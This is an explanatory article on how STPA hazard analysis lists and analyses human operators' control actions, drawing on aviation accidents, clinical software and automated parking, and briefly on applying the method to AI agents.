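# How STPA analyses treat human operators who can act in open-ended ways, and what that offers for AI agents

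## What STPA asks of a controller, and why people fit it awkwardly

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out how a system could do harm, ideally while they can still change the design. Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) based it on STAMP, an accident model Leveson put forward in 2004. With older methods, analysts mostly look for parts that might break and the chain of failures that would follow. In STAMP, accidents come from inadequate control and can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) reports wide use of STPA in aviation, defence and the car industry.

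STPA has four steps. The analysts agree on what must not happen, model who controls what, search that model for actions that would be dangerous, and explain how each one could come about. The standard account is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), whose running example is an airliner's braking system. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (Harrington, 2025) introduces the method with an easier example, a doctor treating a patient.

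### A doctor and a patient

The first step is to name losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. For healthcare, Harrington suggests death or injury of patients or staff, damage to equipment or facilities, and loss of reputation or financial viability. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Harrington's two examples are that patients receive less than the acceptable standard of care and that patients lose trust in the healthcare system. Neither mentions a doctor, because "the doctor misreads the chart" is a possible cause of a hazard, and analysts who write down causes this early tend to overlook the less obvious ones.

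The next step is the control structure, a diagram made of control loops. In the doctor's loop, the doctor is the controller, who makes the decisions, and the patient's health is the controlled process. An arrow down from doctor to patient represents the control action, which Harrington labels "treatment". An arrow back up represents feedback from examinations, test results, what the patient says and the electronic health record. The controller also contains a mental model and a control algorithm. The mental model is what the doctor believes about the patient's condition, based on feedback, training and earlier diagnoses. (For a computer, analysts call this a process model.) The control algorithm is how the doctor gets from those beliefs to a decision, using procedures, experience and judgement.

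A real analysis joins many such loops. Hospital administrators and regulators sit above the doctor and issue their own control actions. An arrow represents a command, and Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to assume nothing about whether anyone follows it. Patients, for example, don't always take their tablets.

In the third step, the analysts check each control action for unsafe control actions, meaning those that lead to a hazard in a stated context. A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The examples here are Harrington's, lightly reworded.

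| How the control action is unsafe | "Provide treatment", by a doctor |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | No treatment when the patient needs it |
| The controller gives it | Treatment when the patient needs none, or for a condition the patient does not have |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or out of order | Treatment too late to address the condition |
| The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long | Treatment that ends before the condition eases, or goes on long after |

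The bottom row applies only to actions that continue over time. Harrington's counter-example is a US Food and Drug Administration audit of a device maker, which either takes place or does not.

Each of these entries has to state the context in which the action is unsafe. Treatment is not unsafe in itself, and Leveson and Thomas point out that engineers would never include an action in the design if it were always unsafe. The context has to be the true situation, not the controller's belief about it. A proper entry would be "The doctor gives the drug when the patient is allergic to it." The analyst would not write "The doctor gives the drug in the belief that the patient has no allergy" here, because a mistaken belief is a cause, and STPA covers causes in its fourth step.

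In that last step the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why a sensible controller might do the unsafe thing, or why a safe action might not take effect. *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study of clinical alert software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, sorts scenarios by where in the control loop the problem lies. A doctor may decide badly despite having good information, or the information may be late, missing or wrong. The doctor may also order the right treatment, but the order never arrives, or the treatment arrives and the patient's body does not respond to it. In one scenario, alerts about grave and trivial risks look the same on the screen, so a clinician may not realise that a particular alert matters. The scenarios are meant to identify problems like this that a designer can fix. Because STPA is a worst-case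 method, the analysts do not estimate how likely each scenario is.

### Where the list of actions comes from

All of this starts from a list of control actions. An analyst can't ask when "provide treatment" would be unsafe until someone has written "provide treatment" on the diagram. For a machine, the list is rarely hard to make. The computer that controls an airliner's brakes can send only the commands its designers gave it, so they can list them all.

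A controller's action repertoire is everything it could in fact do. For the brake computer, the repertoire is nearly the same as the list of control actions. Nobody designed a doctor's repertoire, which includes prescribing, operating, telephoning a colleague, waiting to see what happens, copying last week's note into today's record, and walking out of the room. For a person, the list is a selection from the repertoire, and analysts usually select the actions the person needs to meet certain responsibilities. This difference matters for the remark about actions that are always unsafe, which holds for machines because engineers decide what a machine can do. A doctor can sign for a check that nobody made, and no engineer added that ability or can remove it.

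Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe control action "provably complete", but that completeness applies only to each action on the analysts' list. The controller may not give a listed action, or may give it in the wrong circumstances, at the wrong time or for the wrong duration, and these four kinds do seem to cover every way that action could be unsafe. With *n* actions on the list, the analysts have 4*n* cases to consider, none of which covers an action missing from the list.

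The gap is slightly narrower than this suggests. When a doctor does something odd instead of treating the patient, the analysts will have an entry for the failure to treat, but not for any harm the odd action itself causes.

Whether an act is on a controller's list also depends partly on how broadly the analysts label the actions. Harrington's "treatment" is so broad that it includes prescribing a drug for an unapproved use. MIT's slides *STPA Applied to Health Information Systems* (2025) have "treatment, medications, tests, procedures" on what looks like the same arrow. Thomas and colleagues, in their main table, give clinicians four actions: providing treatment, ordering treatment, ordering a diagnostic test and entering patient data. These three lists came from researchers at the same university, writing about the same profession in the same year. Harrington would not call the differences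 a fault, and no single list is the correct one. But a broad label can group very different errors together, as "Provides treatment when the patient does not need it" does by covering both a needless aspirin and a needless amputation.

Synensys' *FDA System Safety within Laboratory Data Exchanges End of Base Year Report* (2023), a joint project with Leveson's group at MIT, is a full-scale analysis of how laboratory results move through American healthcare. The team interviewed fifty people from across the system and identified several hundred potential unsafe actions. The medical practitioner's unsafe actions take up about five pages of tables in an appendix, while the practitioner's loss scenarios take up about nineteen pages. Scenarios are wordier than table entries, so the ratio proves little, but it suggests that much of what the analysts had to say about practitioners went into the explanations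 in the scenarios.

People who favour STPA concede that human work is hard to fit into it. Harrington says that no model will represent a system entirely, and that the aim is to build a useful one. In the same thesis, Harrington criticises older techniques for starting by breaking the job into well-defined tasks, when a manager's work doesn't follow the same procedure each time. STPA handles such work better because a control action needs no fixed place in a sequence, but the analyst still has to name the action.

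Leveson's 2026 paper also observes that operators in process plants used to control equipment directly, following step-by-step procedures. Now they mostly supervise automation, which takes problem-solving that is hard to write down as a procedure in advance. ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), guidance from the United Nations' civil aviation agency, is mostly favourable to STPA. But it lists as a limitation the difficulty of precisely modelling how front-line workers adapt to conditions in real time, which it attributes to the method's roots in engineering.

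### Unforeseen contexts and unlisted acts

A person can surprise the analysts by taking a familiar action in circumstances the analysts did not think of, or by taking an action they never wrote down. These cases are easy to confuse, but STPA handles them quite differently.

An example of an unforeseen context is a doctor prescribing a drug that reacts badly with one from an outside clinic, with no alert because the clinic codes its treatments differently. The action, "provide treatment", is on the list. The third step can catch this case because analysts have to think of situations in which providing treatment is dangerous. They may not think of this one, though Thomas and colleagues did.

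Another example is a 2012 landing in Moscow, which Leveson and Thomas describe. After a soft touchdown in a crosswind, the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, and without that signal the thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots expected the reversers to work as they always had, and quickly applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and eventually hit a highway embankment. Adding engine power is an ordinary action for a pilot, but it was dangerous here because the reversers had not deployed.

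Thomas and colleagues report that clinicians often have to sign off a task that is impossible to do, because the software will not otherwise show the next screen. This is a workaround, a departure from the prescribed way of working that gets the job done despite an obstacle. It is not one of the four clinician actions in their main table, so the third step cannot catch it, however carefully an analyst checks each box.

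The sign-off does appear in their study, but in the fourth step, where it helps explain why a clinician who has seen too many wrong alerts might stop trusting them and fail to order a test. Many of the scenarios came from the analysts' interviews with people who knew the work. Thomas and colleagues say that neither their table nor the longer list behind it is exhaustive.

Some criticism of STPA concerns contexts far more than actions. Harel (2026), in *STPD*, argues that the method presupposes that engineers can largely identify the hazards at design time, and that the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so nobody could list every unsafe control action. The arithmetic is right, since twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient already allow more than a million combinations. But analysts write contexts in broad terms, such as "when the patient needs treatment",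 and refine them where it seems worthwhile, rather than working through every combination. Harel is also arguing for a rival extension of STPA, which is a reason for some caution. Even a complete list of contexts would not add the impossible sign-off to the table, because the missing part is the action.

The same problem now comes up with AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task by choosing and carrying out their own steps with tools such as a command line, a browser or email. On paper, an agent with a command line has a single control action, "run a command", but that covers most of what a computer can do. This looks a lot like the doctor's "treatment", which is also a broad label for actions that nobody has listed. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) examines how readily analysts can apply STPA to AI systems, and Leveson expects AI in process control to make the difficulties of human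 operators worse. Engineers who want to analyse an agent this way can draw on the work of analysts who have already had to decide which actions to list for pilots, nurses and managers, and what to do about the ones they left off. Whether those decisions suit an agent depends on why they worked for people, to the extent that they did.

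## The flight crew in the STPA Handbook's wheel-braking example

Leveson and Thomas teach STPA using the example of an airliner slowing down on the ground. The hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. They split this hazard into ten sub-hazards, including too little deceleration after landing and any acceleration during landing, and then write matching constraints. One constraint is that the aircraft must decelerate at a set rate within a set time of landing or of a rejected takeoff (one the crew abandon while still on the runway).

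The physical wheel brakes, a computer called the Brake System Control Unit (BSCU) and the flight crew work together to meet these constraints. The BSCU's Autobrake function applies the brakes automatically after landing, and its anti-skid function pulses them when the wheels skid. The crew can brake through the BSCU or bypass it. Because the STPA Handbook is the method's standard text, this worked example is the nearest thing STPA has to an official treatment of a human operator.

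### From responsibilities to control actions

A responsibility states what a controller must ensure, without saying how. Leveson and Thomas give the crew four responsibilities, R-5 to R-8, and derive from them what the crew must be able to do.

| Responsibility of the flight crew | Control action it calls for |
|---|---|
| R-5: Decide when to brake | Brake manually |
| R-6: Decide how to brake (Autobrake, normal or manual) | Brake manually; arm and set the BSCU |
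| R-7: Configure the BSCU and Autobrake before braking | Arm and set the BSCU |
| R-8: Monitor braking, and in a malfunction disable the BSCU and brake manually | Disarm the BSCU |

The full table, in an appendix, lists five control actions for the crew: braking with the pedals, arming Autobrake, disarming it, powering off the BSCU and powering it on. The analysis includes no other way for a pilot to act on the wheel brakes.

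Much of R-5 to R-8 is mental work, which doesn't appear on the list. Deciding happens inside the controller. Monitoring leads to feedback instead. The crew can't notice a malfunction without some sign of it, so the designers have to supply a fault indication. An analyst who started from the cockpit switches might never have asked for one.

Deriving the list of control actions from responsibilities can also leave out things the crew could do that no responsibility requires. Leveson and Thomas tell reviewers to check that the list includes every control action the responsibilities require, but they don't suggest a check for other actions. For instance, most airliners have a parking brake, but nothing in R-5 to R-8 requires one. An analyst would probably include it by adding a responsibility to keep a parked aircraft still. Once "set the parking brake" was on the list, setting it while the aircraft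 was moving would be an obvious unsafe control action.

Analysts list an action because it has a proper use, then look for its misuses in the third step. This works well for brakes, because most of the harm a pilot can do with them comes from using them at the wrong moment. It works less well for actions like a clinician signing off a task that nobody could have done. No responsibility calls for a false sign-off, so an analyst who lists only "complete the task" may not think of it.

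### Powering off the brake computer

Leveson and Thomas use "Power Off BSCU" to show how STPA's third step applies to people. Switching off the computer brings in an alternate braking mode, which the crew want if the computer is malfunctioning, but it also disables Autobrake and anti-skid. The entries below, slightly reworded, combine the Handbook's short example with the fuller table in its appendix.

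| How the control action is unsafe | "Power Off BSCU", by the flight crew |
|---|---|
| The crew do not give it | The BSCU stays on when the wheel brakes behave abnormally |
| The crew give it | The BSCU goes off when the crew need anti-skid and the brakes are working normally |
| The crew give it too early or too late | The BSCU goes off before Autobrake or anti-skid has finished, or too late to bring in the alternate mode |
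| The crew stop it too soon or continue it too long | Not applicable |

If the BSCU stays off too long, the analysts record that under "Power On BSCU" as an action the crew took late or not at all.

Inverting each entry then gives a constraint, for example that the crew must power off the BSCU when the wheel brakes behave abnormally. Engineers can build a constraint like this into a computer as a requirement, but for people it becomes an instruction. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a set of tutorial slides by the Handbook's second author, uses the same four columns for both, with "Controller X shall provide" the command in one version and "Operator X shall provide" it in a second version headed "Operator procedures".

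In the chapter's one worked loss scenario for the crew, the wheel brakes behave abnormally and the crew receive a BSCU fault indication. They do not power off the BSCU because their operating procedures did not include that step for that indication.

The scenario finds a cause that somebody can fix, and it doesn't blame the pilots, who had good information and followed the book. It also depends on a particular picture of them. Leveson and Thomas say that training, procedures and past experience all shape a person's decisions, but in this scenario the procedures settle the matter. A crew with a feel for the aircraft might have switched off the BSCU anyway. The scenario doesn't rule that out, since it only has to describe one way for things to go badly. (An appendix has a fuller model of human decision-making, with advice to bring in human factors experts, and other researchers have taken this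 further.)

### Keeping the list short

Besides starting from responsibilities, analysts keep the list short through abstraction. An airliner may have two or three pilots, but Leveson and Thomas begin with a single "flight crew" that collectively gives commands and receives feedback. They also advise against listing every button, switch and lever in the cockpit. An analyst can begin with a broad action, such as a climb manoeuvre, and later refine it into specific commands, such as those for pitch and thrust.

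The STPA Handbook says a label should indicate the type of command when the analyst knows it, and that "Commands" alone is a mistake. By that standard, the AI agent's "run a command" is too vague, although it is hard to say what more specific labels would be for an agent with a command line.

Leveson and Thomas say that STPA handles humans in the same way as other components. Twice in the slides, Thomas asks "What about human interactions?" and answers with the same diagram as before. The third step keeps its four columns, and the fourth has prompts such as "Op incorrectly believes B because …". When a pilot switches off the BSCU before Autobrake has finished, the problem involves both the pilot and the computer, and analysts can trace it through both without changing methods. But they also list a person's control actions as they would a machine's. Thomas describes control actions as "possible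 actions by controllers", which, taken literally, would be an enormous list for a person. The driving examples on the slides are actions such as accelerate, brake, steer and shift.

Analysts have a good reason to keep to lists of this size. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a hypothetical small system with 5 components and 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. They assume one unsafe control action of each of the four kinds for every control action, and four kinds of loss scenario for each unsafe control action.

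This growth is linear, not exponential as they call it, because each control action adds 4 unsafe control actions and 16 scenarios. The work grows mainly when an analyst refines the control actions. For example, replacing one climb manoeuvre with three separate commands raises the number of scenarios from 16 to 48.

The crew's five control actions give 20 boxes. Leveson and Thomas filled only 15, but some boxes hold two or three entries, so the total is 24 unsafe control actions. At four scenarios each, that would be 96 scenarios for the crew's control of the brakes alone. The work is still manageable. Leveson and Thomas describe a team of eight that analysed a highly automated manufacturing process in three weeks, working about 300 hours in total.

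AI may make it easier to write long lists of unsafe control actions. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o, now an old model, the wheel-braking diagram and had it write 50 of them. Reviewers who knew STPA judged 39 correct and useful. With newer models, the length of the list may soon matter much less. But all 50 entries concerned the wheel-braking system, because an unsafe control action has to refer to a control action already on the diagram, and somebody still has to decide what goes on the list.

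Leveson and Thomas openly use the table of unsafe control actions as a filter. They say that a person choosing an action can go wrong in a very large number of ways, and that the table limits how many scenarios the analysts have to write. For a complex system, they consider it hopeless to examine every potential flaw and ask whether it could cause harm.

The four kinds of unsafe control action are complete only for actions already on the list. In the slides, Thomas illustrates them with a single safe control action that prevents a hazard, and shows the ways to get it wrong, such as leaving it out, mistiming it or giving too much of it.

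### Orders that a crew may ignore

Leveson and Thomas's rule is that a control structure "does not assume obedience". Air traffic control can instruct a crew, but the diagram does not assume that the instruction is correct, that it arrives or that the crew follow it. The later steps are supposed to examine each possibility.

The STPA Handbook also says that analysts may not want everyone to obey all the time, because someone may have good reason to disregard a control action in an unexpected situation. Pilots, for example, can disobey air traffic control when the safety of the flight requires it. The chapter does not say where an analyst should record this possibility.

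Suppose air traffic control tells a crew to descend when another aircraft is just below them, and the crew refuse. In the third step, an analyst can record the instruction as an unsafe control action by air traffic control. If "descend" is on the crew's own list of control actions, the analyst can also record the descent they avoided: "The crew descend when another aircraft is just below them." Inverting this gives the constraint that the crew must not descend in that situation, which requires them to refuse the instruction. The constraint exists only if an analyst thought of the situation beforehand.

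The refusal itself has no obvious place in the analysis. In the fourth step, Thomas has analysts ask how control actions could "not be executed or followed properly", which covers commands that people receive and do not follow. But this question is meant to explain how ignoring a command can lead to a hazard, so an analyst would use it for a crew who ignored a correct instruction. When ignoring an instruction prevents the hazard, there is no loss and so no loss scenario.

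Analysts leave out rescues of this kind on purpose. In one entry for the BSCU, Autobrake applies the brakes during a normal takeoff. Leveson and Thomas point out that the pilots might notice at once and switch it off, with no harm done. They keep the entry anyway, because STPA is a worst-case method and analysts should not make assumptions about how capable the pilots are or how they will respond. This is sensible advice for someone designing a brake computer, because sooner or later a pilot will be slow to react.

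The drawback is that the analysis contains little about the freedom a crew needs. If an analyst foresees the need for an override, it can become a responsibility. R-8, which requires the crew to disable a faulty BSCU, is close to this, although the crew are above the computer in the hierarchy, so disabling it is supervision rather than disobedience. An override that nobody foresaw appears nowhere in the analysis, so the tables would not change if a designer later removed the crew's ability to perform it.

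### The Moscow landing

In the Handbook's account of the 2012 landing in Moscow, the pilots expected the thrust reversers to deploy and applied high engine power, which pushed the aircraft forward. The Interstate Aviation Committee, which investigated the accident, gives a more detailed and more critical account on its official page, *TU-204 RA-64047 29.12.2012* (2013).

The aircraft touched down at about 230 km/h, about 900 to 1,000 metres along a 3,060-metre runway. The crew moved the reverser lever to "maximum reverse" in one motion, although the flight manual required them to stop at an intermediate setting and check that the reversers were in position. The reversers did not deploy, and forward thrust rose to about 90%. The spoilers, panels on the wings that help press a landing aircraft onto its wheels, had not extended automatically, and the crew did not extend them by hand. The wheel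 brakes were also ineffective because they needed the aircraft's weight on the landing gear.

Two seconds after the lever moved, the flight engineer reported that the reversers had not deployed. The lever stayed at maximum for about eight seconds, and the aircraft sped up. The crew later tried again, with the same result. The aircraft left the runway at about 215 km/h, 32 seconds after touchdown. According to the accident database Aviation Safety Network, the rough ground beyond the runway finally compressed both sides of the landing gear, and the spoilers and reversers deployed. Five of the eight people on board died.

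None of the crew's five control actions for the wheel brakes involves thrust, so that list alone would have missed the error. But this is only a matter of scope. Leveson and Thomas treat reverse thrust as a separate subsystem alongside the wheel brakes, and an analysis of the whole landing would have to include it. With "command reverse thrust" and "extend spoilers" on the list, the main errors fit the standard columns:

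- The crew command maximum reverse before the reversers have deployed (too early).
- The crew keep the lever at maximum while the engines push the aircraft forward (too long).
- The crew do not extend the spoilers by hand when they fail to extend automatically (not given).

The example also includes the hazard, since acceleration during landing is one of the ten sub-hazards. It even includes the trigger. Leveson and Thomas list conflicting air and ground signals in a crosswind landing as one reason the BSCU might not know that the aircraft has landed. It is easy to fit an accident into the analysis afterward, but an analyst would not have to invent a new kind of action to describe what the crew did, because they used an ordinary control in a situation where it had the opposite of its usual effect.

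The level of abstraction would have mattered more. If the list had included only the action "slow the aircraft", an analyst could easily have missed the skipped stop at the intermediate setting. An analyst who treated the crew as a single controller would have concluded that the crew had the right information two seconds after the lever moved, when the flight engineer spoke up. To explain the next six seconds, the analyst would have to treat the captain and the flight engineer separately and examine what they communicated to each other.

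The entry about the spoilers may be the most important of the three. FlightGlobal reported that the manufacturer's test crew took a nearly identical aircraft to 230 km/h, extended the spoilers by hand and applied the brakes. The manufacturer concluded that the Moscow crew could still have stopped on the runway after their first mistakes. The manufacturer had an interest in that conclusion, but the investigators also list the failure to extend the spoilers as one of the causes.

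The investigation found that the reverser control and locking mechanism was out of adjustment on both engines, although Leveson and Thomas present the accident as one in which no component failed. The switches that detect weight on the wheels were working as designed. According to IAC, the fault in the reverser mechanism could appear only if a crew broke the flight manual's procedure for reverse thrust, so the accident required both the faulty mechanism and the skipped step. The investigators also describe the captain's handling of reverse thrust as a regular deficiency, which the airline missed because it did not carry out the required checks.

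## A stalled airliner and a self-parking car

In the STPA Handbook's worked loss scenario for a flight crew, the pilots make a mistake because their procedures omit a step. A missing step doesn't explain the actions of a pilot who has the right procedure and doesn't use it, or of a driver who has never opened the manual. In the 2017 MIT thesis *Engineering for humans*, France observes that STPA makes analysts consider how conditions can lead to an "error" but gives them little guidance on why people behave as they do. France's extension of STPA, also called Engineering for Humans, is meant to explain why an unsafe action can look appropriate to the person taking it.

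Analysts who use the extension still list the control actions and use the same four columns to find unsafe control actions. The extension then adds a step in which they examine what the operator believed, how the operator came to believe it, and how those beliefs led to the action.

### Earlier extensions

Thornberry (2014) had tried this before France, in *Extending the human controller methodology in systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, by adding two kinds of cause to the three that analysts already considered for a human controller. The first was flawed detection and interpretation of feedback, which covers both a pilot who misses a warning and one who hears it but misunderstands it. The second was the "inappropriate affordance of action". In ecological psychology, an affordance is something that a person's surroundings allow the person to do, as a door handle allows pulling. An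 affordance would be inappropriate if, for example, a cockpit made an action easy when it was dangerous.

Thornberry tried out the categories on the In-Trail Procedure, a proposed manoeuvre that lets an airliner change altitude past others on the same route, mainly over oceans, where air traffic control has no radar. An STPA analysis of the procedure already existed, and Thornberry found additional causes by re-analysing it. A closer look at how people perceive and interpret things also added new instances of unsafe control actions, though in principle an analyst has finished identifying those by the end of the third step. The additions seem to have been new ways for listed actions to go wrong rather than new actions. A second pass over any analysis is likely to turn up something, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the new categories.

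Montes (2016), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, analysed the In-Trail Procedure again using a more elaborate scheme. The scheme traces information from its source, through detection and belief, to the action, and also covers workplace design and organisational influence. France judged that no extension had yet become both widely accepted and easy to use.

France's own version is deliberately simple. Thomas (2018), in *A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions*, notes that the more complex a model of human behaviour is, the harder it is for engineers to understand. Few car designers are psychologists, and France wanted to give designers and human factors experts a common framework for discussion.

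### Why a driver might not brake

France and Thomas developed the extension with engineers at General Motors, using a feature called Automated Parking Assist. *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016) presents the work. The driver's listed actions are steering, braking, shifting and accelerating, and the driver can also switch the feature on and off. The analysis then has five steps.

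The analysts first identify an unsafe control action, such as the driver not braking when the car is parking itself and the computer does not react to an obstacle.

Next they identify the mental model variables, which are the facts the driver must get right to act safely. Here the variables are whether parking assist is on, whether the computer is reacting appropriately, and whether an obstacle is in the car's path. An analyst can take all three directly from the unsafe control action, because each corresponds to part of its context.

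The third step is to ask how the driver could be wrong about each variable. Green and colleagues sort the possible flaws into three types.

| What the driver is wrong about | Example |
|---|---|
| The state of the system | The driver thinks parking assist is on when it is off |
| How the system behaves | The driver thinks the computer is reacting properly and will brake |
| The surroundings | The driver thinks there is no obstacle, or sees one without realising that it is in the car's path |

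They also distinguish between being wrong and being unsure. A driver who is unsure whether there is a pedestrian behind the car may turn round and look, but one who is wrongly confident that nobody is there has no reason to.

In the fourth step, the analysts ask how the false belief arose. Suppose the driver thinks parking assist is on when it is off. The feature may have switched itself off without the driver noticing, or the driver may have noticed a change without understanding what it meant. In Thomas's later version, the driver briefly grabs the steering wheel, which switches the feature off, and then doesn't steer because they think the car is still doing it. Each of these causes needs a different remedy. A louder chime might help a driver who didn't notice the change, but would do little for one who didn't understand it.

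The last step is to explain why a driver who knows that parking assist is on, that there is an obstacle ahead and that the computer hasn't reacted yet still does not brake. Green and colleagues suggest that the driver may not know that the brake pedal works while the feature is on, may decide to switch the feature off instead, or may still be waiting for the computer to act. They also advise analysts to consider the driver's other goals.

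A full scenario combines these steps. For example, parking assist switches itself off halfway into a space, and the driver doesn't notice. The driver sees a bollard but waits too long to brake, believing that the feature is still on and will brake for it as it did last time. The driver isn't careless or badly trained, and an engineer can address almost every part of the scenario. Green and colleagues say that the extension can suggest solutions as well as problems, and that engineers can use it before they have a simulator or a prototype.

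The extra detail takes time. *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* (Stoll, 2020) applies the extension to the safety pilot of an experimental German aircraft. The scenarios for six of the pilot's unsafe control actions fill about twenty pages of an appendix.

### Four designs for the same feature

Green and colleagues analysed four versions of parking assist, each giving the computer more to do than the last. The level numbers come from SAE, a standards organisation for vehicle engineers. The letters distinguish two designs within the same level.

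| | Level 1 | Level 2a | Level 2b | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the computer does | Steers | Also brakes | Also shifts and accelerates | Also detects obstacles and responds to them |
| Driver's unsafe control actions | 42 | 41 | 38 | 44 |
| Computer's unsafe control actions | 5 | 13 | 28 | 28 |
| Total | 47 | 54 | 66 | 72 |

The driver's row hardly changes as the computer takes over, and the Level 3 driver, who has the least to do, has the most unsafe control actions. The car still has a steering wheel and pedals, so the driver can still misuse them, and can now also misunderstand what the computer is doing.

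The entries change more than the totals. The driver's lists for Levels 2b and 3 share 32 entries, so the move to Level 3 removes 6 and adds 12. The computer's 28 entries stay the same, presumably because detecting obstacles gives it a better basis for using its existing commands but adds no new ones. The driver's new entries may concern handovers, since a Level 3 system requires the driver to take over when prompted.

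These numbers help an engineer see what a design change affects. When a manufacturer moves from Level 2b to Level 3, 60 of the 66 existing entries still apply, and the team can concentrate on the rest. The numbers don't measure risk, because a scraped bumper and an injured child can each be one entry.

France presents the parking study as a demonstration that the extension can compare designs by their effect on the operator's behaviour. But the counts of unsafe control actions come from the third step of ordinary STPA, which the extension doesn't change. The extension adds explanations of why the driver might commit each one, and a manufacturer choosing between designs would need to compare those too. Two designs could each have 40 unsafe control actions for the driver, but the driver might have far more reasons to commit them in one design than in the other.

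### Air France 447

*Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017) demonstrated the extension on a pilot's control of pitch during stall recovery, using scenarios from the loss of Air France Flight 447. In 2009 the Airbus A330 stalled on its way from Rio de Janeiro and fell into the Atlantic, killing everyone on board. A wing stalls and loses lift when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. A pilot recovers by lowering the nose.

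An airline pilot can take more actions than a driver. In Thomas's diagram of a flight crew, the pilots alone control the flaps, landing gear and speedbrakes. They share control of pitch, roll and trim with the autopilot, and they also choose the autopilot's modes and targets. For Air France 447, the important action is the pitch command. A pilot can act unsafely by giving a nose-up command when the aircraft is close to a stall, or by not giving a nose-down command once it has stalled.

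The relevant mental model variables include the aircraft's speed, whether it has stalled, and whether the computers will prevent a stall. Whether they will depends on the "control law", the rules the computers use to interpret the pilot's stick movements. Under normal law, the computers do not let the aircraft stall. After the airspeed sensors iced up, the aircraft switched to alternate law, which lacks that protection.

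The crew appear to have been wrong about more than one of these. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they either thought the stall warnings were spurious or took the airframe's shaking as a sign that they were flying too fast. The aviation website Code7700 adds that pilots learn that the aircraft cannot stall under normal law and spend all their flying time in it, so the crew might understandably have still thought "we can't stall" after the law had changed.

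These beliefs went uncorrected for several reasons. The airspeed readings were unreliable, and according to Human Factors 101's *Air France Flight 447*, the cockpit did not directly display the angle of attack, which at one point exceeded 40 degrees. The two control sticks were not linked, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. The stall warning sounded repeatedly, but a pilot who thought it was false would learn little from hearing it again.

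Those beliefs help explain the pilots' actions. Raising the nose is a reasonable way to slow an aircraft that is flying too fast, and a pilot who thinks a stall is impossible has no reason to begin a stall recovery. NASA's *The Loss of Air France Flight 447* (2012) lists among the immediate causes a series of wrong inputs that followed "a cascade of prompts from aircraft systems". The crew also recognised that they had lost reliable airspeed data but did not carry out the checklist for that problem. The Handbook's scenario leaves out this situation, in which the procedure exists and the crew don't follow it.

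Thomas gives a complete chain of this kind for another crash, that of Asiana Flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. The pilot flying raised the nose when the airspeed was low and the engines were idling. The pilot was following a sensible rule, to pitch up when manually abandoning a landing, and expected the autothrottle to "wake up" and add thrust. It did not, because it was in a mode called HOLD. The pilot had asked for the flight director, which displays guidance to the pilots, to be turned off. The pilot assumed that the other pilot had done this, and so thought the autothrottle had left HOLD.

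The recommendations address different links in this chain. One is to make the autothrottle wake up in HOLD mode too, and another is to find a way to confirm such callouts.

As with the Moscow landing, hindsight makes the analysis easier. It is hard to say whether a team working from drawings of the A330 would have thought of a pilot who mistakes a stall for excessive speed. The analysis also risks focusing too much on one pilot's mind. *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure* (2016) argues that it is inappropriate to attribute the loss of awareness on Air France 447 to the crew, and analyses the whole system instead. An analyst can partly meet this objection by following the control structure upwards to training and aircraft design, as Thomas does for Asiana 214.

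### Leaving the seat

In all these examples, the dangerous act involves a control that the analysts had already listed. Suppose instead that a driver gets out to check the gap while the car is parking itself. The analyst may already have an entry for a driver who does not brake for an obstacle. The advice in the extension's last step to consider "alternative driver controls/actions" could then lead the analyst to think of a driver who has left the car. The unlisted act would enter the analysis as a cause of the failure to brake, just as the clinicians' false sign-off entered as a cause. But Green and colleagues' example is a driver who switches parking assist off, which is another ordinary control.

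Thomas has a closer example, an electronic gear shifter that springs back to the same position after every use, so the driver can't tell by touch which gear the car is in. The US road safety regulator criticised it as unintuitive. The driver's only command in Thomas's diagram is the choice of gear, but the table lists "Driver exits vehicle when vehicle is not in park" as the unsafe control action, even though getting out of a car is not a command to the gearbox.

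A stricter analyst could have kept to the list by writing that the driver does not select Park before getting out. That wording captures the same hazard and treats getting out as part of the context. The same approach works for other unlisted acts, but only if the analyst has thought of the act and some listed action, done at the right time, would have made it safe.

Thomas also mentions a solution that avoids the problem. In an Audi with a similar shifter, the software applies the parking brake if the driver gets out, so the designers did not need to know why someone might leave the car in gear.

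Misuse of a feature is sometimes easier to handle, because the driver may be using an ordinary control for an odd purpose. Thomas cites an incident in which the driver of a Volvo XC60 accelerated, apparently expecting the car to stop for pedestrians. Volvo replied that pedestrian detection was an optional extra, and Thomas adds that it probably wouldn't have worked anyway because the driver was accelerating. Any list of a driver's control actions would include "accelerate", and the belief that the car will brake is a flaw of the second type in the table above. An analyst who follows the advice to consider other goals might also think of a driver who wants to show the feature off to friends.

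A driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to fool a sensor is a harder case, because the act is neither steering nor braking. An analyst would be more likely to find it by asking how the computer's information about the driver could be wrong. The act would then appear in the computer's loss scenarios and would not be added to the driver's own list.

*Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations* (Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten, 2021) applied the extension to drivers who were already ignoring instructions. When a container terminal in a Dutch port closed, road signs diverted lorries to a holding area, but many drivers went to the closed terminal anyway. The analysts found 92 unsafe control actions and more than 400 loss scenarios across the system, and proposed 29 measures. The analysis included a driver using social media to tell others to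 head for the closed terminal, an action outside any responsibility a port manager would give drivers.

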